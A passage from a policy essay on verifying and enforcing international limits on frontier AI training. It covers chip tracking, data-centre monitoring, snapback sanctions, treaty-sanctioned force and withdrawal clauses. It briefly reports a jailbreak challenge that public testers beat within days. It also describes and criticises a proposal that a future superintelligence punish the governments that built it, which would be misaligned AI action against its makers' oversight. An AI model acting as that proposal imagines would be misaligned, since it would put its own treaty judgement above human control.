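10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10⁵ seconds,

or about 2.3 days (half that with 8-bit arithmetic). The government would still have more than two days in which to answer the first letter. When inspectors entered the building on day six, the run would have used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would pass 10²⁵ after about 23 days.

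The procedure therefore cannot prevent this kind of violation, but crossing the threshold is not yet a catastrophe. The run would still be smaller than the one behind DeepSeek-R1, and nobody knows how much compute it takes to build a system the others can no longer stop. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several proposals, one of which would start the ban at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷.

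| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Could satellites pick out the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 8 months | Yes, and it is hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6 years | Probably, unless somebody conceals it |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years | Seldom |
| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | over 600 years | No |

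If 10²⁵ FLOP were enough to train a dangerous model, a hidden run could finish in 23 days. The six days of procedure would leave the other parties 17 days to detect the run, deliberate and act. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷ FLOP, they would have years. Better algorithms shorten all these times. If they cut the compute needed threefold in a year, the 23 days would fall to under eight.

Small clusters are harder to find, but training runs on them take longer. With 1,000 chips, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP lasts almost eight months, during which somebody may talk or make a mistake. The most worrying sites have between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, because a run there is quick and a determined government might still be able to hide the site.

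Occasional visits to declared data centres would be too infrequent to catch cheating in time. Under the draft, governments would update their chip registers every 90 days, and if inspectors came only that often, 10,000 chips could perform almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP between visits. The draft instead requires continuous verification on site, and chips whose use inspectors cannot verify must stay off. American regulators already do something similar by keeping two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. People or sensors always in the building could detect cheating within hours, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to all the chips from a single point. Letters and challenge inspections would then matter mainly for undeclared sites.

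### Finding the chips

Chip supply records are the best place to start looking for cheating, because few companies can make the parts. ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the tracking of new chips to work.

Chips that companies have already sold are more of a problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is roughly the most a hidden cluster could contain, and a hundred times as many as in the example. Even a complete sales record shows only who bought a chip, and the chip may have moved since. Scher and colleagues estimate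 smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

States can use satellites and other national technical means to check declarations without the other side's permission. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs rows of large cooling towers that look out of place on a building of some 2,000 square metres. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four below that size. Smaller clusters are harder to spot because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The estimate that satellites can find clusters down to about 10,000 chips rests on this single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.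 But Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a state actively conceals a site, nobody can rule out 10,000 or even 100,000 hidden chips.

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which use nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while office buildings use much less at night. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, so inspectors could use the records to list sites to visit, but not to tell which ones contain AI chips. Foreign inspectors would also need the local electricity company's cooperation.

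Hidden chips should become less dangerous as they age, because they typically last only a few years and a cheat cannot replace them if inspectors track all new production. But if algorithms kept improving at the threefold rate, a cheat who lost half the hidden chips each year could still do more with the remaining ones than the year before, so the research limits matter for detection too.

Whistleblowers can reveal projects that satellites miss. A large secret project needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report it. If each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent with 20 people and 87 percent with 200. The 1 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently. It also leaves out timing, and a report might come two years too late. A government would choose its staff for loyalty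 and could threaten their families, which is why the MIRI draft promises asylum to whistleblowers and their relatives.

Inspectors can interview people instead of waiting for someone to volunteer information. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, few enough for governments to follow many of their careers. If dozens of them left their jobs and nobody could say where they now worked, inspectors would have reason to look harder. But honest people also change jobs or misremember things, and trained liars can get through an interview.

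A challenge inspection can settle a suspicion raised by other evidence. Anyone inside a building can immediately see whether it is a data centre. But inspectors have to know which building to enter, and the draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Each one also requires consensus in a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

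### Finding out what the chips are doing

Locating a data centre does not show how it is used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists four things that inspectors have to establish. They must confirm that the declared work is what the operator says it is, that it follows the rules, that the declared data centres do no other large-scale work, and that there are no large undeclared data centres. A sensible cheat would exploit whichever of these the inspectors check worst, and even excellent sensors in known data centres would not detect a hidden one.

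On-site monitors include cameras, power meters and taps on the network cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference, so slow cables can largely confine a cluster to running existing models. Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the declared work on computers they trust and check whether the results match. Engineers could add much of this equipment to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could then check an operator's account against raw evidence, though somebody would still have to judge whether the work was allowed.

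Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to tell whether somebody is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. The hardest case is AI systems that do AI research, because inspectors cannot distinguish it from ordinary programming by measuring power use.

On-chip mechanisms could record what each chip does and sign the record cryptographically. They would give a more complete view than any other method. But both governments would have to trust the companies that design and manufacture the chips, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Some AI chips already have such features, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions.

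Human inspectors could get around many of these technical problems. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff and read, but not change, internal messages, code and experiment logs. Companies already collect most of this information. Unlike a power meter, an inspector who reads the logs could see whether AI systems were doing prohibited research.

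This is probably the strongest form of verification that governments could start soon, but it covers only declared companies. The essay is too confident about the rest. It argues that production records would let the two countries count chips with confidence, but a total would not locate the roughly one million chips whose owners are unknown. This verification would also reveal to a rival nearly everything a company knows. The essay replies that spies can steal these secrets anyway. That may be true of many companies today, but a government that believed it could protect its best laboratory would have much more to lose.

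### Access that reassures one side can expose the other

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that a trade-off in monitoring explains why arms control is so rare. On Daley's account of their argument, a state will limit its weapons only if it can see enough to judge whether its adversary is doing the same. But that access may also reveal weaknesses in the inspected state that the other could exploit in a later crisis or war. Sometimes no level of access provides enough assurance without exposing too much, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

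The size of this problem depends on the technology. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large and immobile and have one obvious purpose, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who visits one may also see a company's trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big industrial sites, but one cluster may serve a chatbot, a permitted experiment and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking for forbidden training could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

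Negotiators have sometimes found a level of access that worked. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside former missile factories but could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor a data centre's power and network connections from the perimeter, which would protect more secrets than going inside but reveal much less about the work done there.

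Daley argues that verification problems in AI affect one another, so progress on one can worsen another. The argument combines Coe and Vaynman's warning with two others from arms control: better monitoring can also be better spying, and politicians, rather than engineers, decide how much doubt is acceptable.

Suppose China, worried about espionage, shares only the total electricity use of its data centres. American analysts cannot tell from this whether a banned run is under way, and opponents of the agreement in Congress call it unverifiable. The United States asks for detailed network records. By then, AI tools have become better at finding violations in such records, but the same tools can also use the records to work out the timetable of a Chinese military project. China therefore offers less, which leaves more doubt and strengthens the opponents' case.

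Daley does not show that this cycle must end in failure, and some of its steps depend on political choices. Governments could test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate, and agree on what it can detect and what it leaks. Scientists did this for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, although an AI agreement could hardly wait that long. The equipment could also release only a narrow answer, such as whether a run stayed below the limit, and let the inspected side check what information leaves the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks of this kind. Daley considers the approach unproven for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

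Daley assumes that both countries keep developing AI and only warn each other of large training runs, so their companies' secrets stay valuable. Inspections might be easier to accept under a halt, because a rival could not legally use a stolen training method. The method would still be valuable to a government planning to break out of the agreement.

### What is ready now

The main studies agree fairly well on which methods governments could use soon.

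| Method | Readiness | Assessment by |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Usable now, but labour-intensive and not continuous | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Usable with little preparation, effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| Network taps and power sensors | Probably possible to circumvent without much more development | Baker and colleagues |
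| Secure monitoring by the chips themselves | Two to five years, with weaker versions in months | Scher and colleagues, citing an earlier study |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify detailed rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Counting from the paper's publication in July 2025, that would be mid-2030. One way would be to install purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results without revealing secrets. Even after five years, Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, since armed forces are unlikely to let rivals examine how their weapons work.

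The five-year estimate may be too long for a simpler agreement. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that inspectors must respect military secrets. A temporary limit on very large training runs, with inspectors on site, would be technically easier to verify. But the five years start only when governments make a serious effort.

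Companies have begun testing monitoring systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot system, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to check work by recomputing it. It also reports that the startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. A rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, but tests like these can expose weaknesses before governments depend on the equipment.

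Money alone may not speed up the development of verification mechanisms much once a crisis has begun. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn that some mechanisms need engineering steps that must be done in sequence, and they argue for starting early because there may be no time after a disaster. Unfinished technology would not by itself prevent an agreement, but until the equipment is ready, governments would face an uncomfortable choice between intrusive human inspection and switching chips off.

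### Could the United States verify Chinese compliance?

David Sacks, a leading Trump adviser on AI, said on Fox News in September 2026 that verifying whether China honoured any AI commitments would be impossible. He contrasted this with the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." The remark appears in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

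Cheating on some AI commitments could be detected. American satellites can find the largest Chinese data centres without Chinese help. If China admitted inspectors, they could use existing methods to check whether a known site was training a large model. Verification of Soviet promises was also incomplete, which is partly why the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions.

Sacks has a better case against a strict and lasting halt. The United States could not currently rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips in China, and the equipment for reliable remote monitoring does not exist yet. If the gain from cheating is very large, even a small chance of an undetected breach may be too much risk. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, also objects that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on computing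 power, factories, talent and energy. Inspectors can count chips and factories quite well, but they would also have to find out what the chips were being used for, which was not necessary with missiles.

None of this helps if China refuses to admit inspectors, and Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown. China would also need proof of American compliance. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. To get inspectors into China, the United States would have to admit Chinese inspectors.

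## What should happen when a party cheats or leaves?

The strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961, when debate about a nuclear test ban focused on detecting secret tests, that inspectors could find a breach in time and still achieve nothing. A government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can talk the others out of responding, get around their response or put up with it. Iklé had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) that the risk of detection deters cheating only if the consequences would outweigh the gains.

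Fred Iklé had low expectations of how countries would respond to a detected violation, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* He thought economic and political sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones. He also thought the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies over a violation it could no longer undo, and that world opinion would be little help because people forget.

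Iklé also distinguished two kinds of military response. A restorative response brings back the situation before the agreement. If one side secretly tests a bomb, for example, the other resumes testing. A punitive response goes further, for instance with new military spending that leaves the cheat worse off than if it had complied. He doubted that restorative responses would deter much, since the cheat gains if undetected and loses nothing if caught.

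The simple model of cheating gives the same result. To deter cheating, the chance of being stopped must be at least *B* / (*B* + *L*), where *B* is the prize and *L* is the loss from being stopped. When a response only restores the old situation, *L* is zero, so the required chance is 100 percent whatever the prize, and even 99 percent would not be enough. The exception is a state that values the agreement itself, because it would lose something if the agreement ended.

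The standard legal response to a breach is to restore the balance between the parties. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may suspend its own obligations if another party's serious breach radically changes everyone's position, as a serious breach of AI limits probably would. If China caught the United States training a banned model, China could start training too. That would bring back the race both had signed the agreement to avoid, and it might not even restore the balance, because the United States would have a head start. A punitive build-up would make the race worse. A useful response to an AI breach therefore has to stop the project or impose a loss on the cheat alone.

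The injured parties also need other governments to help penalize the violator. Roberts observes that a breach of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's. Superintelligence would threaten everybody, if Scher and colleagues are right, but only governments that agree with them would act accordingly. Other governments must also be convinced that cheating occurred. By 2001 many American allies had come to doubt Washington's allegations of cheating, partly because it had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Some of them probably also found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to impose penalties.

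### Penalties that start automatically

Governments can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on the response before anyone cheats. The best-known example is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran accepted limits and inspections, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members can normally veto new sanctions, so the negotiators reversed the vote. Under paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231, if one participant notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by another, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted (UN News, 2025). If that resolution failed, the old sanctions came back. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, describes this mechanism, known as snapback, as a reverse veto, because a single permanent member could restore sanctions but not block their return.

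Britain, France and Germany used the clause on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which also failed. The sanctions returned at the end of the month over the objections of two permanent members, which would have been impossible without such a clause. A year later, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, referred Iran to the Council. Observers saw the move as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

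Iran, Russia and China never accepted that the sanctions had returned. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's own dispute procedure, which passes through a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board and can take 50 days. Sedehi notes that the three European governments had earlier made the same argument against Iran. The critics also argued that the Europeans had broken their own promises by going along with American sanctions, and so could no longer claim rights under the deal. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification. Paragraph 11 of the resolution supports Britain when read alone, but the critics read the resolution together with the full deal, which is annexed to it. Iran maintains that the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025. It repeated this in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec.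 Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

The clause triggered the sanctions, but the committee that oversees them decides by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from listing a new company, looking into a violation or even adopting an agenda. In September 2026 the two countries vetoed a panel of experts that would have monitored the sanctions. By then the committee had no chair and could do no work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). Two weeks later the United States was seeking a substitute body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but Sedehi expects that many states may decline to apply them.

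Snapback was also a restorative penalty in Iklé's sense, since it restored the sanctions Iran faced before 2015. It set back the inspectors too, because Iran responded by moving to suspend its latest agreement with them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

An AI agreement could copy the clause and avoid some of these weaknesses. The parties could agree that a country receives new AI chips only while the governing council keeps renewing its supply, and that any council member can block a renewal. Few companies make the parts, so the penalty would need cooperation from a handful of governments instead of nearly two hundred. However, a country could abuse the power to block a rival's supply on its own. The United States could cut off China's supply to gain a commercial advantage, and China could do the same to any country that buys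 its chips.

Snapback is also slow. In 30 days, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cutting off new chips would not stop the ones already running. Automatic penalties would suit lesser breaches, such as filing a chip register late or denying inspectors entry, because the facts are usually clear and nobody has to act within days.

### From a complaint to the use of force

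The MIRI draft leaves nearly all decisions about how to respond until after a suspected violation. If an exchange of letters does not settle a concern, Article XI lets the complaining party take it to the Executive Council. The council can share what it knows, ask the technical body for documents and hold closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or tighter restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also respond by recommending "protective actions", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or force against prohibited AI development. As Scher and colleagues note, the council of the Chemical Weapons Convention can likewise recommend penalties and bring serious cases to the UN.

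Surrendering hardware is the most useful of these penalties. Unlike a restorative response, it leaves the violator worse off, and it also slows a second attempt. A state that had to give up 90,000 of its 100,000 H100s would need 23 days instead of 2.3 to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But the violator has to hand the chips over, and a government that has just risked a secret training run may refuse.

The council would probably also struggle to rule against either of its founders, the United States and China, which are its only initial members. If a finding of violation needs consensus, as a challenge inspection does, each can block a finding against itself. If the accused has no vote, the accuser decides alone. The parties could add neutral members or let an independent panel decide, but both great powers would then have to accept a ruling from outsiders on their most important technology.

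Article XII allows any single party to take protective actions without the council's prior approval if there is "credible evidence" that a state or private group, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or is about to start. The party may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy them by military force. Except in emergencies, it should first try trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

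Under the draft, the action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must publicly state what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and may not use the operation to annex territory or change a regime. The operation must end once the coalition certifies that the threat is over. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or to retaliate, and the council reviews each case afterwards. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for disputes, hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before acting, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

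### The legal objections

The draft justifies protective actions by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and many lawyers hold that states may not use force in self-defence before an attack begins. Others accept force against an imminent attack, and usually cite the test that the American statesman Daniel Webster set out in 1841, after British forces destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*. Under this test, the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation. Using force against a data centre that might produce a dangerous model in six months would not normally meet even this test.

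Governments have mostly resisted a wider reading. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a bomb, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues list other operations as precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These show that states do use force in this way, but whether it was lawful is still in dispute.

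A treaty could perhaps make it legal for members to disable one another's data centres. Consent can make a foreign operation legal, and a state that signed Article XII would have consented in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. But a government could withdraw its consent while the aircraft were on their way, and lawyers disagree about whether the earlier promise would still count. The treaty also could not authorise attacks on countries that never signed it. They would not have consented, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter override those under any other treaty, so two countries cannot give themselves a new right to bomb a third.

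The Security Council can authorise force without an armed attack if it finds a threat to the peace. A coalition led by the United States and China would hold two of the five vetoes, which makes this route more realistic against a smaller state. If the violator were the United States or China, it could veto the authorisation. Non-military measures raise fewer legal problems. Export bans are generally lawful, and lawyers disagree about whether cyber sabotage counts as force.

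### Pretext, error and escalation

Article XII also leaves much to the attacker's own judgement. The attacker decides whether the evidence is credible, whether an emergency excuses it from trying sanctions first, and when the threat has passed, unless the coalition certifies sooner that it has. A large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces as well as AI developers, so a government that wanted to cripple a rival's economy could destroy the rival's data centres without breaking the ban on annexation and regime change. The council could condemn the attack afterwards, but probably would not if the attacker were one of its two members.

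A government that attacks in good faith can also be wrong. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons. Roberts notes that the United States apparently failed to persuade its critics that the factory had been involved in weapons work. Inspectors can at least visit a suspected data centre if the host allows it, and a refusal would also be informative. But the less time a government has, the more it will rely on intelligence it cannot show to anyone.

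The promise not to retaliate is least reliable from the states most likely to be attacked. A state that has secretly broken the agreement on training has already broken one promise, and a state outside the agreement never promised not to retaliate. If the target has nuclear weapons, even a limited strike could lead to a much larger war. The prospect of an attack could also lead a cheat to put its chips underground or spread them among more sites, so that attackers would need a bigger operation to be sure of stopping it.

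Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, answers some of these objections in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. People don't regard taxation as banditry, even though the state ultimately backs it with force, because they know the rule and can avoid the force by paying. He argues that an AI treaty should work the same way, with force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". The coalition should state the threat plainly and in advance, so that no government triggers it by mistake. If a nuclear-armed North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, for example, the United States and China should say that they are terrified and will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. Yudkowsky considers vague language more dangerous than an explicit threat. Hitler may have misread Britain's polite warnings over Poland in 1939, and Saddam Hussein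 seems to have misread American diplomats before invading Kuwait in 1990.

The argument is sound where the danger is misunderstanding. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for stating protective actions in the text, whereas other arms control agreements leave them implicit. Doing so also lets them set limits on the use of force. But a clear threat does not always work. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council publicly gave it until 15 January 1991 to leave and authorised force if it stayed. Saddam Hussein understood the threat but did not withdraw.

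A taxpayer can also look up what they owe and appeal to a court. The draft's limits on training and chip clusters are about as clear as a tax table, but "activities aimed at developing" superintelligence is a vague category, and the government that feels threatened would decide what it includes. Force would be easier to avoid if the parties allowed it only in response to a short list of facts that inspectors could confirm, such as an undeclared cluster of more than 10,000 H100s whose owner had refused access for 48 hours. That rule would cover fewer dangers, but it would make it much harder for a government to use an alleged violation as a pretext for force.

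### Punishment by the future AI

The essay *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A state with superintelligence could ignore any penalty other states imposed, so Manheim leaves the penalty to the superintelligence. If it shared human values, it would understand treachery, and it would know about the agreement because the text would appear throughout its training data. It could then punish the people who had built it by cheating, or refuse to reward them.

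This is very easy to try, but how much it deters cheating depends on how likely the cheat thinks the penalty is. Suppose the prize for cheating is worth 100 and the AI would take away 150. A leader who feared no other penalties would hold back only if they thought there was at least a two-thirds chance that the AI would do this. If it would take away 1,000, a 10 percent chance would be enough.

But a government that built superintelligence in secret would presumably train it to obey that government. Manheim accepts this possibility but replies that such a system would be untrustworthy, and therefore disastrous for its makers. The makers may well think an obedient system is the only kind they can trust. It is also odd to encourage future AI to punish governments based on its own reading of a treaty meant to keep people in control. Manheim claims only that the proposal would shift incentives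 at least a little.

### How a state could leave

A government can also leave an agreement openly. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice. The United States has not ratified the Convention but treats much of it as customary law.

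Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, if the change removes an essential basis of the state's consent and radically transforms its remaining obligations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) says an AI agreement would most likely meet this test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because the change must also be one the parties did not foresee, and people who draft AI treaties often discuss this one. Courts also apply the article strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that changed circumstances allowed it to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube.

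Most arms control treaties have an exit clause, so these default rules seldom matter. Finke surveyed the clauses in a number of agreements:

| Agreement | Notice required | Has a state used the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Yes, North Korea, though many states reject its withdrawal |
| START I (nuclear missiles and bombers) | 6 months | No |
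| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year | Yes, the United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1 year | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Yes, Japan |

The typical arms control clause lets a state leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, not the six months Finke gives.

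A short notice period doesn't seem to make states leave a treaty, though the sample is tiny. No state has used the three-month exit from the Biological Weapons Convention, but staying in doesn't prove compliance. Boris Yeltsin admitted, as Russia's president, that his country had violated the convention. A state that plans to cheat is often better off staying, since it keeps its reputation and can watch what the others are doing.

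### Twelve months or four

The MIRI draft has no end date. A state can withdraw under the usual clause about extraordinary events, with 12 months' notice. During that year it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also put its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under the council's control or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still face protective actions if it works towards superintelligence.

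Scher and colleagues say that these duties go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. They want the long notice to allow time for dismantling, so that the remaining members do not feel they have to attack. They also worry that if one country left to race, others would follow. A departing state would lose its chips and its seat but still be bound by the ban. Hardly any government would use such a clause honestly. One that wanted superintelligence would announce its withdrawal and keep the chips, and the other members would have to decide whether to use force. The year's notice helps them only if inspectors stay in the data centres throughout.

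Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, once far behind, has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. Companies have planned to build the largest data centres in as little as 12 months, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, and would fall at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause.

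The two proposals differ mainly because Scher and colleagues worry about a member leaving, while Finke worries about an outsider catching up. The MIRI draft would deal with the outsider through sanctions and, if necessary, force. Finke assumes that members can't reliably stop others from building up computing power, and that concern for their reputation is the main reason the great powers would keep their word. If Finke is right, members could lose their lead during 12 months of continued restraint. But the short notice would also help a member that simply wanted to race. It could plan its training run while still inside, leave after four months, and reach 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 H100s within three days.

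### When the limits should end

The members could also decide together that the limits have served their purpose. None of the treaties in Finke's survey specifies when to decide this. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting limits on AI. Researchers should have years of success in solving problems of alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and should agree that their methods work. Governments should have strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project should do the further development. Finke sorts possible conditions into types and judges them mainly by how accurately they would track the danger. The secondary criteria are how much freedom the conditions leave governments, how easily everyone can check them, and whether earlier treaties have used them.

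The conditions for lifting the limits that are easy to check tend to be poor guides to safety. A fixed date is the simplest, but developers would spend the last years before it preparing to race. Game theorists would expect trouble even earlier, because players who know which round of a repeated game is the last have no reason to cooperate just before it. Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents. However, a quiet period under the limits is little evidence of what would happen without them, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could arrange an accident.

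People can set a technical test too low, even though it looks more objective. In one experiment that Finke cites, testers with good incentives spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten questions, and none succeeded with all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If the first result had been the condition for raising the limit, governments would have raised it by mistake. A panel of experts could weigh more evidence, but governments would hesitate to give it the decision because they might disagree with it or care more about unemployment than about extinction.

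Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. The members would then have to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Governments protected the ozone layer in a similar way. In 1985 they committed mainly to research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke, however, wants binding limits on AI from the start.

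As with snapback, the outcome depends heavily on what happens when members disagree. Under Finke's proposal, a deadlock after five years would end the limits, so the government most eager to resume development could get its way by refusing every condition. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock keeps the limits in force, so the most fearful government could prolong them for decades. Fearful governments would be unlikely to accept Finke's rule, and confident ones would be unlikely to accept MIRI's. A compromise would be to let the training limit rise by a set factor after five years unless a majority objected, so that neither side would get everything it wants by default.

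### How expensive should leaving be?

If leaving is easy, the agreement restrains nobody who really wants to leave. If it is very hard, cautious governments may not join. Suppose a government expects the agreement to be worth 30 if all goes well. It also sees a one-in-five chance that things change, perhaps because an outsider catches up, and that staying in would then cost it 200. If it can never leave, joining is worth

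0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 = −16,

and it stays out. If it can leave at a cost of 40, joining is worth 24 − 8 = 16, and it signs. It would still sign if leaving cost anything less than 120.

A member could use the same exit to race. If it would gain 100 by racing, the penalty for leaving must exceed 100 to deter it, so in this example the right penalty is between 100 and 120. If the gain is 1,000, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to keep members in is far too large for them to agree to. The numbers are invented, but the range of workable penalties is likely to be narrow or empty for any agreement on a technology that might bring lasting dominance.

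The draft requires any member that leaves to give up its chips, whatever its reason. This rule works badly for a member that leaves because it fears an outsider, since it would have to disarm while facing that threat. The parties could reduce the penalty for members with a good reason to leave, but then someone else would have to judge the reason, and states have kept that judgement for themselves in almost every arms control treaty. The parties could also make leaving less necessary. If inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to the limit, all the members could raise the limit together, under continued inspection, until they had dealt with the threat. Each member would then have the protection it wanted from an exit clause without having to leave.

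## How are weaker states held to an agreement?

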